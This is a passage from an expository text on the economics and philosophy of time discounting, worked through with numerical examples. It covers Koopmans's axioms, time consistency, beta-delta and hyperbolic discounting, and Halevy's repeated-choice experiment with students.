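U = u(x₁) + b · u(x₂) + b² · u(x₃) + …

This is exponential discounting if b is less than 1. Step 4 relies on the same kind of uniqueness that let us rescale the utilities of Cardiff and Bangkok without changing any preference.

Dropping the constants is harmless here because every stream has the same number of periods, but it would matter if the agent's choices affected how long she lived. *Aggregating utility across time*, a blog post on decision theory, compares a life of eleven stages with utility 1 each to a life of one stage with utility 10. The long life has the higher total, 11 to 10. If we subtract 2 from the utility of every stage, the totals become −11 and 8, and the short life ranks higher. Comparing sums over lives of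 different lengths therefore requires a meaningful zero, which preferences over streams of equal length do not provide.

### Why the factor must be below 1

The five steps work equally well if b is 1 or 1.1, at least for comparing streams that differ in only finitely many periods. Continuity and sensitivity together rule out such values. Suppose that b is 1, that utility equals consumption, and that the agent compares these two streams:

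- A: 10 in every period.
- B: nothing in the first period and 10 + ε in every later one.

If ε is 0.01, B has made up for the initial loss after 1,000 further periods and is ahead from then on. If ε is 0.0001, this takes 100,000 periods. If b is greater than 1, the gains make up for the loss even sooner. However small ε is, B eventually overtakes A, so the agent must prefer B. As ε shrinks to zero, B approaches the stream with nothing in the first period and 10 ever after. By continuity, this stream must be at least as good as A. Yet it is worse in the first period and no better in any other, so an agent who is sensitive to the first period and likes consumption must prefer A.

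With b = 0.99, an extra ε in every period after the first is worth only 99ε in total. The agent then prefers A whenever ε is below about 0.101, and the contradiction disappears.

HET Website draws from this the ethical lesson that a planner who does not discount could justify starving the first generation in return for tiny gains that last forever. The sensitivity postulate was meant to stop the planner from ignoring one generation because it is only one among infinitely many. Discounting protects the first generation but gives later ones less weight.

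Koopmans's argument also had a technical gap. If utility has no upper limit, consumption can grow so fast that even a discounted sum is infinite. For example, if utility equals consumption, consumption doubles every period and the discount factor b is 0.9, each term of the sum is 1.8 times the one before. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that Koopmans applied his axioms to all streams, which forces utility to be bounded, a consequence he had not foreseen. Savage's theory of expected utility had the same problem.

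They solve it by restricting which streams the agent has to rank. The main condition, tail robustness, requires, roughly, that the sufficiently remote future hardly matters. If a stream is better than some constant level of consumption, it must still be better when that constant level replaces the stream's own consumption after a late enough date. With this condition, they prove that an agent satisfies their axioms if and only if she maximizes a discounted sum with a discount factor between 0 and 1. When consumption may grow by 2 per cent a period and utility equals consumption, the discount factor has to be below 1/1.02, or about 0.98.

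### Equal treatment of generations

A planner might respond by giving up the sum and looking for some other ranking that favors no generation. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond showed that continuity stands in the way of this too. No complete and transitive ranking of infinite streams can have all of these properties:

- It is continuous, with the distance between two streams equal to the largest gap at any date.
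- It treats generations equally, so that rearranging the utilities of finitely many generations makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- It counts a stream as better if one generation gains and none loses.

For example, the first generation in stream X has a utility of 0. The generations after it form longer and longer blocks, and utilities rise from 0 to 1 within each block: (0, 1), then (0, 1/2, 1), then (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) and so on. Stream Y is the same except that the first generation has a utility of 1, so Y is better than X.

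We can rearrange X by giving the final 1 from the block (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) to the first generation. We then move the block's other values one place later and put the first generation's old 0 at the front, which gives (0, 0, 1/3, 2/3). The new stream is exactly as good as X, because only finitely many generations have exchanged places, and it differs from Y by at most 1/3 at any date. If we instead use the block that rises in steps of 1/100, the largest gap from Y is 1/100. Streams exactly as good as X therefore come as close to Y as we like, so by continuity Y cannot be better than X.

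The conflict depends on how we measure the distance between streams, so this choice can determine whether equal treatment is possible. Suppose the distance is the sum of the gaps at all dates. In the block with steps of 1/100, there are 100 gaps of 1/100 each, so the rearranged stream is at a distance of 1 from Y. The distance is the same for every other block, so the rearranged streams never approach Y and continuity no longer implies anything about Y.

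Koopmans reported a similar obstacle in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. He said that no utility function over all consumption paths is neutral about timing and also satisfies other reasonable postulates. But a planner does not need to rank every conceivable path to find the best one available. In the growth model Koopmans presented, an optimal path still exists at a discount rate of zero, but not at any lower rate.

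### Period utilities that differ by date

Koopmans needed stationarity to make all the period utilities versions of one function. If we drop it, the agent can keep the original sum with a separate uₜ for each date. She is still time consistent if at each date s she ranks what remains of her life by the tail of the same sum:

uₛ(xₛ) + uₛ₊₁(xₛ₊₁) + uₛ₊₂(xₛ₊₂) + …

If two plans agree until date s, their terms before s are the same and cancel. The sum of the remaining terms therefore ranks the plans in the same order as the whole sum did at the start.

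This argument does not require uₜ to resemble uₜ₊₁. Suppose a woman loves traveling until the day she turns 70 and gets nothing from it afterwards. Her period utility jumps on her birthday, but both at 30 and at 60 she prefers a trip at 69 to one at 71. Koopmans's continuity postulate does not rule out the jump either, because it concerns small changes in how much she consumes at given dates, not shifts of consumption from one date to another.

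Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, shows how far this freedom goes. He considers a consumer who lives off her savings and faces no uncertainty. At evaluation date t, the contribution of consuming c at date s is v(c, s, t), so both her age and the date of her decision may affect it. He proves that she sticks to her plans, whatever the interest rate and her initial savings, if and only if

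v(c, s, t) = α(t) · w(c, s) + γ(s, t)

Here α(t) is positive and rescales all remaining period utilities equally, and γ(s, t) does not depend on what she consumes, so neither affects her ranking. The period utility w may vary with the date of consumption in any way that Drouhin's smoothness assumptions allow.

In one of his examples, a consumer at age t gives consumption at age s a weight of t/s. At 20, she gives age 40 a weight of 0.5 and age 50 a weight of 0.4. At 40, she gives them weights of 1 and 0.8. Although the weights change, age 50 counts for four fifths as much as age 40 both times, so she never changes how she values one relative to the other. Her discount rate at age s is 1/s, which falls from 5 per cent at 20 to 2 per cent at 50.

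Economists nevertheless often say that only exponential discounting is time consistent. Drouhin explains that this is true if the weights depend only on delay and period utility is the same at every age. The usual source for the claim is Robert Strotz's 1956 article, but Strotz allowed period utility to vary with age. A suitable period utility can then cancel out the exponential weights, so they are no real restriction.

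A changing discount rate may also better describe how people consume over their lives. If the discount rate and interest rate are constant, planned consumption always rises, always falls or stays level. Actual consumption tends to rise until middle age and then fall. Drouhin shows that a consistent planner who can borrow freely will produce this pattern if her discount rate increases with age, for instance because her risk of dying does. Other economists explain the pattern by limits on borrowing and uncertain earnings, so the pattern is not decisive evidence against stationarity.

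The case for stationarity as a requirement of reason is weak. Someone who owns a bottle of wine that will be at its best in a particular year has a sensible reason to violate it. Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein, who used the axiom in a well-known theorem, wrote that they knew of "no persuasive argument" for it as a psychological assumption.

### Adding risk

None of the streams so far involved chance. The standard model for risky choices over time combines expected utility with exponential discounting. Webb (2023), in *Dynamic preference foundations of expected exponentially-discounted utility*, points out that an agent can satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms at every date and discount sure payments exponentially without following this model.

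A man might value a payment half as much for every ten years of delay and rank lotteries by the expected value of ln(1 + z), where z is the discounted payment in hundreds of dollars. He always prefers the sure payment with the higher z, so his choices among sure payments are time consistent. Suppose he can choose between $100 for sure and an even chance of $280, with either payment due in ten years. The sure payment has a value of ln 1.5, or 0.405, and the gamble has a value of ½ · ln 2.4, or 0.438, so he plans to gamble. Ten years later the values are ln 2, or 0.693, and ½ · ln 3.8, or 0.668, so he takes the $100 instead.

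Webb's axioms exclude him. They apply to options that pay out once, with both the payment and its date possibly uncertain. When a possible date passes without a payment, the agent removes it and scales up the remaining probabilities. Webb assumes that preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and impatient, and adds three conditions:

- Foregone-risk independence: payments that an option could have made earlier, but did not, make no difference now. A shop owner who ordered from a supplier that delivers on Tuesday or Friday should, after an empty Tuesday, treat it as a supplier that delivers on Friday.
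- Strong time invariance: if two options share some possible payments, the agent's preference stays the same when the evaluation date and all the other payments move later by the same amount.
- Conditional consistency: what the agent plans to choose at a later date, given that neither option has paid out by then, is what she does choose when the date comes.

Strong time invariance and foregone-risk independence together imply the independence axiom. Suppose the agent compares p and q, each mixed with the same chance of a third option r. Strong time invariance lets us move p, q and the evaluation date past the last date at which r could pay. By then r has not paid out, so by foregone-risk independence the agent ignores it and compares only p and q. Her preference between the mixtures must therefore match her preference between p and q. Together with the basic assumptions, independence gives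 an expected-utility ranking at every date, with a utility function U(x, d) that depends on the payment x and its delay d.

The man who changes his mind about the gamble satisfies both of these conditions but violates conditional consistency. Once we add it, exponential discounting follows by an argument much like the one for streams:

1. By conditional consistency, the agent at date a still ranks options by the expected value of U(x, t), where t is the payment date counted from date 0. By time invariance, she also ranks them by the expected value of U(x, t − a).
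2. Both functions represent the same ranking of lotteries, so they differ only in scale and by a constant. Giving a worthless outcome a utility of 0 at every date removes the constant. An extra delay of a therefore multiplies every utility by the same number, D(a).
3. A delay of s followed by a delay of t is a delay of s + t, so D(s + t) = D(s) · D(t).
4. The only continuous functions with this property that are not zero everywhere have the form D(t) = βᵗ. Impatience makes β less than 1.

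The agent therefore maximizes the expected value of βᵗ · u(x). Webb proves that, as in Halevy's result for sure payments, any two of strong time invariance, strong stationarity and strong time consistency imply the third. Any two of them, together with foregone-risk independence, yield the same formula.

Choices between lotteries also let us measure the discount factor. If we only observe choices between sure dated payments, a factor of 0.9 with u(x) = x fits exactly as well as a factor of 0.81 with u(x) = x². Lotteries distinguish the two because someone with u(x) = x² is much fonder of gambling.

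Webb finds conditional consistency compelling as a standard for rational choice, but notes that his framework makes it easier to ignore the past. An agent in it receives only one payment, so the only history she could consider is the earlier payments she might have received but didn't. Someone who consumes in every period, however, may have good reason to let past consumption affect what she wants next.

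### Expected utility over whole lives

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to lotteries over consumption streams as well as single payments. For streams, they imply that the agent maximizes the expected value of some function of the whole stream, but not that this function is a sum of per-period utilities. Lau (2008), in *Disentangling Intertemporal Substitution and Risk Aversion under the Expected Utility Theorem*, uses two lotteries to illustrate what assuming a sum adds. One gives an even chance of high consumption in both of two periods or low consumption in both. The other gives an even chance of high then low or low then high. The first is riskier over the whole life, while the second guarantees that consumption changes between periods. Someone who maximizes an expected sum must find them equally good, because each period has the same odds in both lotteries.

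Lau proposes a function that separates an agent's dislike of ups and downs in consumption from her dislike of risk. He replaces each stream with the constant level of consumption that would be just as good, given her dislike of ups and downs, and then takes the expected utility of that level, using a utility function that reflects her dislike of risk.

The drawback is that past consumption can matter. Suppose a woman's utility is the square root of her total lifetime consumption. She has consumed 100 units and can have either 12 more for sure or an even chance of 30 or nothing. If her past consumption counts, the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 10.70 against 10.58. If it doesn't, the sure 12 units are better, by 3.46 to 2.74. Under Strotz's definition she is time inconsistent, because the formula ranks the options differently when applied only to her remaining life.

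Lau rejects that definition because it assumes that the agent forgets her past. He thinks a consistent agent keeps one utility function over her whole life and updates only her information. That function ranks histories in a fixed order, and an agent who follows it has no reason to abandon her plans.

### Consistency without expected utility over streams

Time consistency does not require expected utility over streams either. David Kreps and Evan Porteus showed this in 1978 with preferences in which the value of a situation depends on current consumption and on the expected value of the next period's situation:

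value now = W(current consumption, expected value next period)

W increases in both arguments but need not be linear in the second. Suppose that in the last period value equals consumption, and that before then

W(c, m) = c + m²/4

A woman will consume 1 in period 1, 1 in period 2, and either 0 or 2 in period 3, depending on a fair coin. If the coin is tossed in period 3, her expected value for that period is 1, so the value in period 2 is 1.25 and the value in period 1 is 1.39. If the coin is tossed in period 2, the value in that period is either 1 or 2. The average is 1.5, which gives a value of 1.56 in period 1. She prefers the early toss even though she cannot use the information.

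Both versions offer the same even chance of the streams (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), so no expected utility over streams can explain her preference. Yet she is time consistent. W increases in expected future value, so replacing what follows one result of the toss with something she will prefer at that point always makes her plan better now. She also uses expected utility in a narrower sense, since at each toss she averages over the situations that could come next. These situations include the uncertainty she will still face, which a consumption stream leaves out.

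According to Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, Kreps and Porteus proved that their recursion reduces to expected utility if the agent is indifferent about when uncertainty ends. Expected utility over streams therefore rests on an assumption beyond time consistency, which a reasonable person could reject if waiting for news makes her anxious.

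Economists use recursions of this kind mainly to separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. In the standard model, someone who strongly dislikes risk must also strongly dislike uneven consumption over time. Kubler and colleagues note that standard models cannot in general combine three attractive properties: time consistency, a complete separation of risk from time, and indifference to when uncertainty ends. Dropping the last can have odd results, such as a consumer who, under one set of assumptions common in finance, would give up about 30 per cent of her lifetime consumption just to learn her fate early. In an experiment by Thomas Meissner and Philipp Pfeiffer, by contrast, roughly 40 per cent of subjects did not care about the timing. The amounts subjects would pay for early news were also negatively correlated with the model's predictions.

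Kubler and colleagues examine an alternative model that gives up time consistency instead. The consumer replaces the risky consumption at each future date with the sure amount she values equally, then adds up the discounted utilities of these amounts. She will generally want to revise her plans as uncertainty resolves. For a common family of utility functions, however, she sticks to her investment plans if and only if the sure return equivalent to the best available portfolio in each period does not depend on what has happened before. When this condition failed in their simulations, the loss from inconsistency was often small. It was about 1 per cent when the consumer was moderately willing to shift consumption over time, and about 4 per cent when she was highly willing.

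## The saver who keeps revising the plan: discounting and time inconsistency

People can also drop a plan when nothing about the future is uncertain. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described a consumer who knows exactly what he will like and what resources he will have, works out the best way to use them, and later changes his mind. Economists usually cite this article, often dated 1956, for the claim that only exponential discounting is time consistent.

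### A plan that does not last

The consumer has a fixed stock to use up by date T and earns no interest on it. At evaluation date τ, he ranks plans by

Φ = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt

where C(t) is his consumption at date t, u is period utility, λ is a discount function with λ(0) = 1, and the integral runs from 0 to T. As with Samuelson's consumer, his best plan leaves him nothing to gain by moving consumption from one date to another. As τ increases, the discount function slides forward. The remaining dates keep their period utilities but get new weights, so his best plan for them may change.

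Strotz separates two reasons for giving a date a special weight. He might value champagne on September 26 because that is his birthday, a reason that belongs in u and is as strong in January as in August. He might also care less about the champagne because September is still far off. This reason belongs in λ and weakens as September approaches. Only the second reason can make him change his plans.

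Suppose a man has $840 to spend over three months, and his utility each month is the logarithm of what he spends that month. He always gives the current month a weight of 1 and every later month a weight of 1/2. With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights, so in month 1 he plans to spend $420, $210 and $210. When month 2 comes, he has $420 left, but month 2 now counts twice as much as month 3, so he spends $280 and leaves $140 for month 3. The table compares him with a man who discounts exponentially, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4.

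| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1, 1/2, 1/2: plan in month 1 | $420 | $210 | $210 |
| Weights 1, 1/2, 1/2: actual spending | $420 | $280 | $140 |
| Weights 1, 1/2, 1/4: plan in month 1 | $480 | $240 | $120 |
| Weights 1, 1/2, 1/4: actual spending | $480 | $240 | $120 |

In month 1, the weight of month 3 relative to month 2 is D(2)/D(1). In month 2, it is D(1)/D(0). The man sticks to his plan only if these ratios are equal. For him to stick to it in later months too, every ratio D(d+1)/D(d) must equal the same number δ, so D(d) = δᵈ. Strotz calls this the harmony case. In his example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 would divide it the same way in 1957.

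This argument relies on the unstated premise that the man uses the same function D in both months, since it takes the ratio D(2)/D(1) from month 1 and the ratio D(1)/D(0) from month 2. Strotz builds this premise, called time invariance, into his formula, where the present date only shifts λ. Without it, the first man could keep his plan. If he gave months 2 and 3 equal weight once month 2 arrived, he would divide his remaining $420 into $210 for each month, as he intended.

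### Weights that change with age

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a general condition for cases like this. They consider an agent, possibly an immortal one, that maximizes a sum of discounted rewards and may use a different discount function at each age. Write w₁(t) for the weight it gives to a reward at date t when it makes its first plan, and wₖ(t) for the weight it gives to the same reward at date k. The agent is time consistent if and only if, for every k, there is a positive number aₖ such that

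wₖ(t) = aₖ · w₁(t) for every t from k onwards

For the agent to keep the same ranking of the remaining plans whatever the rewards, each later set of weights must be proportional to the original weights on the remaining dates. The change then multiplies the value of every remaining plan by the same number. Otherwise, the relative weight of some two future dates has changed, and the agent will reverse its ranking of some rewards on those dates. Suppose date 5 at first counts 0.9 times as much as date 4, but later only 0.7 times as much. The agent at first prefers 10 at date 5 to 8 at date 4, because the 10 is worth as much as 9 at date 4. Later it prefers the 8, because the 10 is worth only as much as 7 at date 4.

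The condition allows very irregular discounting. A woman might give four dates the weights 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. At date 2 she multiplies the last three weights by 1.25 to get 1, 0.5 and 0.375, and at date 3 she gives the last two dates the weights 1 and 0.75. The next period counts for 0.8 as much as the present at date 1, 0.5 at date 2 and 0.75 at date 3, but she never abandons a plan. If she instead reused her first weights at date 2, date 3 would go from half as important as date 2 to four fifths as important, and she might change her mind.

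This covers the consumer from the previous section who at age t gives age s a weight of t/s. According to Drouhin, the result for weights that vary separately with the date of decision and the date of consumption goes back to a 1976 article by H. S. Burness that has received very little attention.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) repeats an example from Lattimore and Hutter in which an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is time inconsistent, but one that plans up to a fixed final date is consistent. Suppose a woman cares equally about this year and the next two, and not at all about later years. In 2030 she prefers $1 in 2032 to $1,000 in 2033, because 2033 is beyond her horizon. In 2031 both years are within it, and she prefers the $1,000. If she instead cared equally about every year until 2060 and not at all about later years,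 she would not reverse her preference. She would be time consistent even though her discounting would not be time invariant, since her horizon would shrink from 30 years in 2030 to one year in 2059.

### Hyperbolic and beta-delta discounting

Most models of people who change their plans keep time invariance and replace the exponential function. The philosopher Craig Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021), describes the pattern of answers that motivates them. Many people say they would take $100 now over $120 in a week, but would take $120 in a year and a week over $100 in a year. Economists often fit such answers with a hyperbolic discount function,

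D(d) = 1/(1 + ρd)

where ρ is a positive constant. Each further period of delay cuts the weight by a smaller proportion than the last.

Beta-delta discounting is simpler. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed it in 1968, and David Laibson took it up in the 1990s. The present has a weight of 1, and any later period has the weight

D(d) = β · δᵈ

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor and β, between 0 and 1, lowers the weight of everything that is not immediate. If β is 1, this is exponential discounting. The man in the first section who gave all later money a weight of 0.8 had β = 0.8 and δ = 1.

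The table shows how three people value $100 and, a week later, $110, assuming each dollar gives one unit of period utility. The exponential discounter has a weekly factor of 0.9, the hyperbolic discounter has ρ = 0.125, and the beta-delta discounter is the man with β = 0.8.

| Wait for the $100 | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Beta-delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 against 99 | 100 against 97.8 | 100 against 88 |
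| 1 week | 90 against 89.1 | 88.9 against 88 | 80 against 88 |
| 2 weeks | 81 against 80.2 | 80 against 80 | 80 against 88 |
| 4 weeks | 65.6 against 65 | 66.7 against 67.7 | 80 against 88 |

As in the first section, the beta-delta discounter takes the $100 if it is immediate but prefers the $110 if both payments are delayed by four weeks. He changes his mind only when the $100 becomes available. The hyperbolic discounter also first prefers the $110, but changes his mind two weeks before the first payment. The exponential discounter always prefers the $100.

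A person can be impatient without being inconsistent. The exponential discounter in the table is the only one who never waits for the extra $10, and he gives a payment four weeks away less weight than the other two do. Callender points out that an exponential discounter may care about almost nothing beyond the present moment and follow a perfectly consistent plan that ruins her.

### Three ways to deal with a later change of mind

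Strotz describes three things that a person with such preferences might do. If he doesn't foresee the change, he makes a new plan at each date and follows it only until the next date. Like the man with $840, this naive planner saves less each time than he had intended. Strotz calls him a spendthrift, and recognizes him in people who resolve to start saving next month or give up smoking after the weekend.

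If he does foresee the change, he may commit himself in advance. The article's epigraph comes from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and to ignore him if he begs for release. Everyday examples include Christmas clubs, savings schemes that people joined despite their low interest. Strotz chose to receive his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. In month 1, the man with $840 would give up to $24 to ensure that he divides the rest equally between months 2 and 3. According to Strotz, people do not commit themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will also pay to keep their options open.

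When commitment is impossible, a person with foresight can look for the best plan "among those that he will actually follow". The man with $840 knows that he will spend two thirds of whatever is left in month 2, so he chooses his spending in month 1 with that in mind. With logarithmic utility he still spends $420, the same as without foresight. With other utility functions, foresight might lead him to save more or less.

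Strotz thought that such a person would end up behaving like an exponential discounter whose rate is the one at which his true discount function falls at the present moment. But he assumed that at each moment the person divides a fixed amount of consumption over a very short interval, and he acknowledged that a version in which people choose one period's consumption at a time seemed more complex. The man with $840 chooses one month's consumption at a time, and Strotz's rule fails for him. His spending falls by a third after month 1 and by half after month 2, whereas an exponential discounter with logarithmic utility would cut it by the same proportion each month.

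Lattimore and Hutter treat the problem as a game among the agent's selves at different ages. They show that an agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent always has a policy that is rational in this game, and so always has a plan it will follow.

### Four Saturdays at the cinema

Foresight may nevertheless leave a person worse off. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin compared naive and sophisticated planners with the same beta-delta preferences, with δ = 1. In one example, a person has a coupon to see one film on any of four Saturdays. The films get better every week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13.

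A time-consistent viewer, with β = 1, waits for the last film. A viewer with β = 0.5 counts a film on any later Saturday at half its value. If she is naive, she believes that once she waits, she will keep waiting until the last film. If she is sophisticated, she correctly predicts what she will do.

| Saturday | Going now | Waiting, for the naive viewer | Waiting, for the sophisticated viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
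| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The naive viewer waits on the first two Saturdays, because half of 13 is more than 3 or 5. On the third, 8 is more than 6.5, so she goes. The sophisticated viewer starts from that third Saturday and works backwards. She knows she would give in then, so on the second Saturday waiting would be worth only half of 8, and she would see the film worth 5. On the first Saturday, waiting is therefore worth only half of 5, which is less than 3, so she goes at once and sees the worst film of the four.

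If she could commit herself on the first Saturday, she would choose the last film, which is worth 6.5 to her then, over the 3 she gets. The naive viewer would see no reason to commit, because she expects to wait anyway.

The result reverses when the cost comes first. O'Donoghue and Rabin use the same four films in an example where she has to miss one to write a report. The time-consistent person gives up the first film. The naive one puts the report off every week, believing she will write it the next, and misses the best film. The sophisticated one puts it off once. She knows that on the third Saturday she would rather see the film worth 8 and lose the one worth 13, so she writes the report on the second, giving up a film worth 5 to avoid a later loss that she counts as 6.5.

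In both examples the sophisticated person acts earlier than the naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for a task people do exactly once, she never acts later than the naive person, because she is rightly more pessimistic about what will happen if she waits. She may act before a time-consistent person would. In a third example, a student would write her best paper on Saturday, but she knows that when Saturday comes she would postpone it until Sunday, so she writes a worse paper on Friday night.

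Even a slight present bias can do great harm if its effects build up. When costs are immediate, it can seriously harm only naive people, who may put off a task again and again. When rewards are immediate, it can seriously harm only sophisticated people, who expect to give in at each later date and so give in a little earlier.

### Which ranking should count

O'Donoghue and Rabin need a ranking of outcomes to measure harm. They use the one the person would have had before the first Saturday, when all the films were still in the future and counted equally. They also considered calling one outcome better than another only if it is better from the point of view of every date, but this rule often leaves outcomes unranked. For example, the viewer prefers the last film to the third one on the first two Saturdays, but not on the third.

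Strotz was less confident. He wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to brothers who share the income from an estate. The oldest living brother divides the income each year, and everyone knows that the next oldest will take over when he dies. Each brother cares about all of them, but to different degrees. The one in charge might set up a trust that the others can't revoke, or spend heavily on his favorites while he can. It is not obvious whose wishes an outsider should respect.

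His practical suggestion resembles the later measure of harm. He would let people commit to a division of their income if it began a couple of years later, because he trusted their judgment of the relative importance of two distant dates. He worried about commitments that bring immediate pleasure but have drawbacks later. Choosing the distant viewpoint needs a separate defence, because the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms give no reason to prefer the earliest ranking. In both the film and the spending examples, the ranking at each date is complete, transitive and compatible with expected utility.

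### Is exponential discounting a requirement of reason?

Many economists took Strotz's article to show that rational people must discount exponentially. Strotz himself saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose best plan keeps changing, and thought that reason only required that person to take the changes into account. The stronger conclusion depends on showing that inconsistency is a fault, and the usual argument is that other people can exploit it.

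Suppose the man with β = 0.8 is due to receive $100 in four weeks. A dealer offers him $110 in five weeks instead, for a fee of $1 now. He accepts because he values the $110 at $88 and the $100 at $80. Four weeks later, the dealer offers him $100 immediately in exchange for the $110 and another $1. He accepts again because he still values the $110, now a week away, at $88, which is less than the $99 he would keep after the fee. He ends up with the $100 he was originally due, after paying $2 in fees.

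A sophisticated planner would refuse the first trade, but the dealer can exploit him in another way. Suppose he is due $110 in five weeks and knows that the dealer will offer him $99 for it in week 4. He expects to accept, which would reduce today's value of what he gets from 88 to 79.2. He would therefore pay up to $8.80 today to make the dealer stay away, although he could keep the $110 for free by refusing the offer.

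This resembles Gustafsson's upfront money pump, except that his agent has cyclic preferences at a single moment. The saver's ranking is coherent at each time, and the loss arises because the week 0 and week 4 rankings disagree. The pump shows that this disagreement can be expensive, but not which ranking, if either, is irrational.

Callender builds what he considers the best argument for exponential discounting and then rejects it. He starts with a gap in the usual reasoning. Someone who prefers $100 now to $120 in a week, but $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, has not reversed any preference. She holds both preferences at the same time, and she might stick to them. Her preferences violate stationarity, which has little appeal as a requirement of reason in itself. To derive it, Callender uses two premises:

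- Preferences should be time consistent, because others can exploit people who reverse them.
- Preferences should be time invariant, because a date in itself is an arbitrary reason to prefer anything. Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls held views of this kind about a person's concern for the different parts of her life.

By the result that Halevy proved, the two premises together imply stationarity. Fishburn and Rubinstein's other axioms then lead to exponential discounting.

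Callender disputes the first premise, arguing that the mere possibility of exploitation doesn't make someone irrational. To exploit a person, a dealer has to know that she will change her mind and what she will then pay, and few of us ever meet such a dealer. Someone whose weights for three successive periods are 1, 0.5 and 0.24 differs from an exponential discounter only in the last weight, which would be 0.25 under exponential discounting. She may never meet anyone who offers her a bet that exploits the difference.

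This reply works better for tiny departures than for a strong present bias. A shop that sells on credit does not need to know any one customer's discount function if it knows that many customers overvalue what they can have today. Strotz noticed that some used-car sellers asked for no down payment and no payments for the first two months. He also noticed that the US Army gave volunteers leave as soon as they enlisted, which attracted people who wanted the security of army life but did not want to start it right away.

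Callender's other objection to the first premise, which does not depend on dealers, is that people learn, forget and acquire new tastes and values. If a man bought a bright orange car today because he had wanted one ten years ago, we would find him strange rather than rational. One might reply that a person's ultimate preferences stay the same, but Callender thinks this makes the standard untestable, because one can always find some constant preference behind a change. He used to like coffee ice cream best and now likes chocolate, but perhaps he has always wanted whichever flavor he would most enjoy. His charge of untestability is strongest if we choose the constant preference after the fact, because a utility function written down in advance, like that of the woman with two shirts, can make false predictions.

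Against the second premise, he argues that we can't separate time from the things that happen in time. People who know they will grow old and die have good reasons to care about dates, and so do people who doubt that a promised reward will survive the wait. He once drove a car so unreliable, for example, that he never filled the tank. Defenders of the premise call these reasons "impure" because they concern death or uncertainty instead of time itself. But to remove them all, we would have to imagine people who do not age or expect to die, and we would learn little from their preferences about how we should discount. If we postpone every event by a year, including birthdays and deaths, we have only renamed the years.

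### Where the two arguments part

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* is more favorable to the exponential standard, although it uses the same two premises as Callender's reconstruction and doesn't claim that they settle the matter. It derives both from temporal neutrality, the view that the position of a good or harm in time has no importance in itself. Position in time can mean whether an event is past, present or future, which changes as time passes, or whether it comes before or after other events, which never changes. If the first kind of position doesn't matter, a person's ranking of options should stay the same as time passes, which is time consistency. If the second kind doesn't matter, moving the options and the evaluation date together should make no difference to the ranking, which is time invariance.

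Temporal neutrality may rule out more discounting than economists want. Ramsey, like many economists before him, opposed any discounting of the future. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* formulates a stricter kind of neutrality, under which even the length of a delay does not matter. Someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would then have to prefer it even if it came a hundred years later. This allows only a discount rate of zero, whereas the weaker kinds of neutrality allow any constant rate.

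The two works disagree about time invariance. Callender rejects it because dates matter to people in too many ways. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* favors keeping it and putting everything that depends on the date into the utility of the outcome, as the philosopher Katie Steele suggested. Champagne on a birthday then has a different utility from champagne a day later, as it did for Strotz. Dates therefore no longer count against invariance, and only the demand for consistency remains in dispute.

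But the exponential form then rules out very little. As Drouhin showed, a period utility that varies freely with the date can cancel out any exponential weights. The woman with weights of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 could put those numbers into her period utilities and count as an exponential discounter with a rate of zero. The standard still requires only that she keep the same ranking of histories from one date to the next. Anyone who demands this has to explain why a person whose wants have changed should still act on her old ones.

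The two works take similar positions on that question. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* allows that the exponential standard may hold only for people whose preferences are stable. Callender grants that the standard makes sense for someone who sets an alarm in the evening, because she will be only eight hours older in the morning and will still want her income, but he suspects such cases are rare.

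## Students asked the same question twice: a test of the three properties

Most experiments on discounting can't show whether people's preferences are as unstable as Callender suspects, because the researchers question people only once. Answers from a single day can violate stationarity, but unless a person's preferences are also time invariant, the violation doesn't show that she will abandon a plan. Halevy therefore questioned the same students again four weeks later, so he could test stationarity, time invariance and time consistency separately.

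### Three switching points

The students were first-years in an introductory economics course at the University of British Columbia. They had to attend a weekly tutorial, where they could collect later payments without extra effort. In week 0 each student filled in a list of twelve choices between $100 immediately and another amount a week later, which rose from $99 to $110 in steps of $1. A student who took the $100 on every line up to $103 and the later payment from $104 onwards had a switching point of $104. Students also filled in a list of choices between $100 in week 4 and another amount in week 5. In week 4 they chose between payments in those two weeks again, without seeing their earlier answers.

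Each student therefore had three switching points:

- x₁: chosen in week 0, for payments in weeks 0 and 1
- x₂: chosen in week 0, for payments in weeks 4 and 5
- x₃: chosen in week 4, for payments in weeks 4 and 5

A student's choices are stationary if x₁ = x₂ (same decision day, different delays), time invariant if x₁ = x₃ (different decision days, same delays) and time consistent if x₂ = x₃ (different decision days, same payment dates). Any two of these equations imply the third, so a student satisfies all three properties, exactly one of them, or none.

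The students also filled in lists with $10 instead of $100. A few students in each tutorial received payments according to their $100 lists, and the rest according to their $10 lists. Each student threw a twelve-sided die to pick the line that counted. For the payments in weeks 4 and 5, a coin toss decided whether a student received what she had chosen in week 0 or in week 4, so she had a reason to answer honestly both times.

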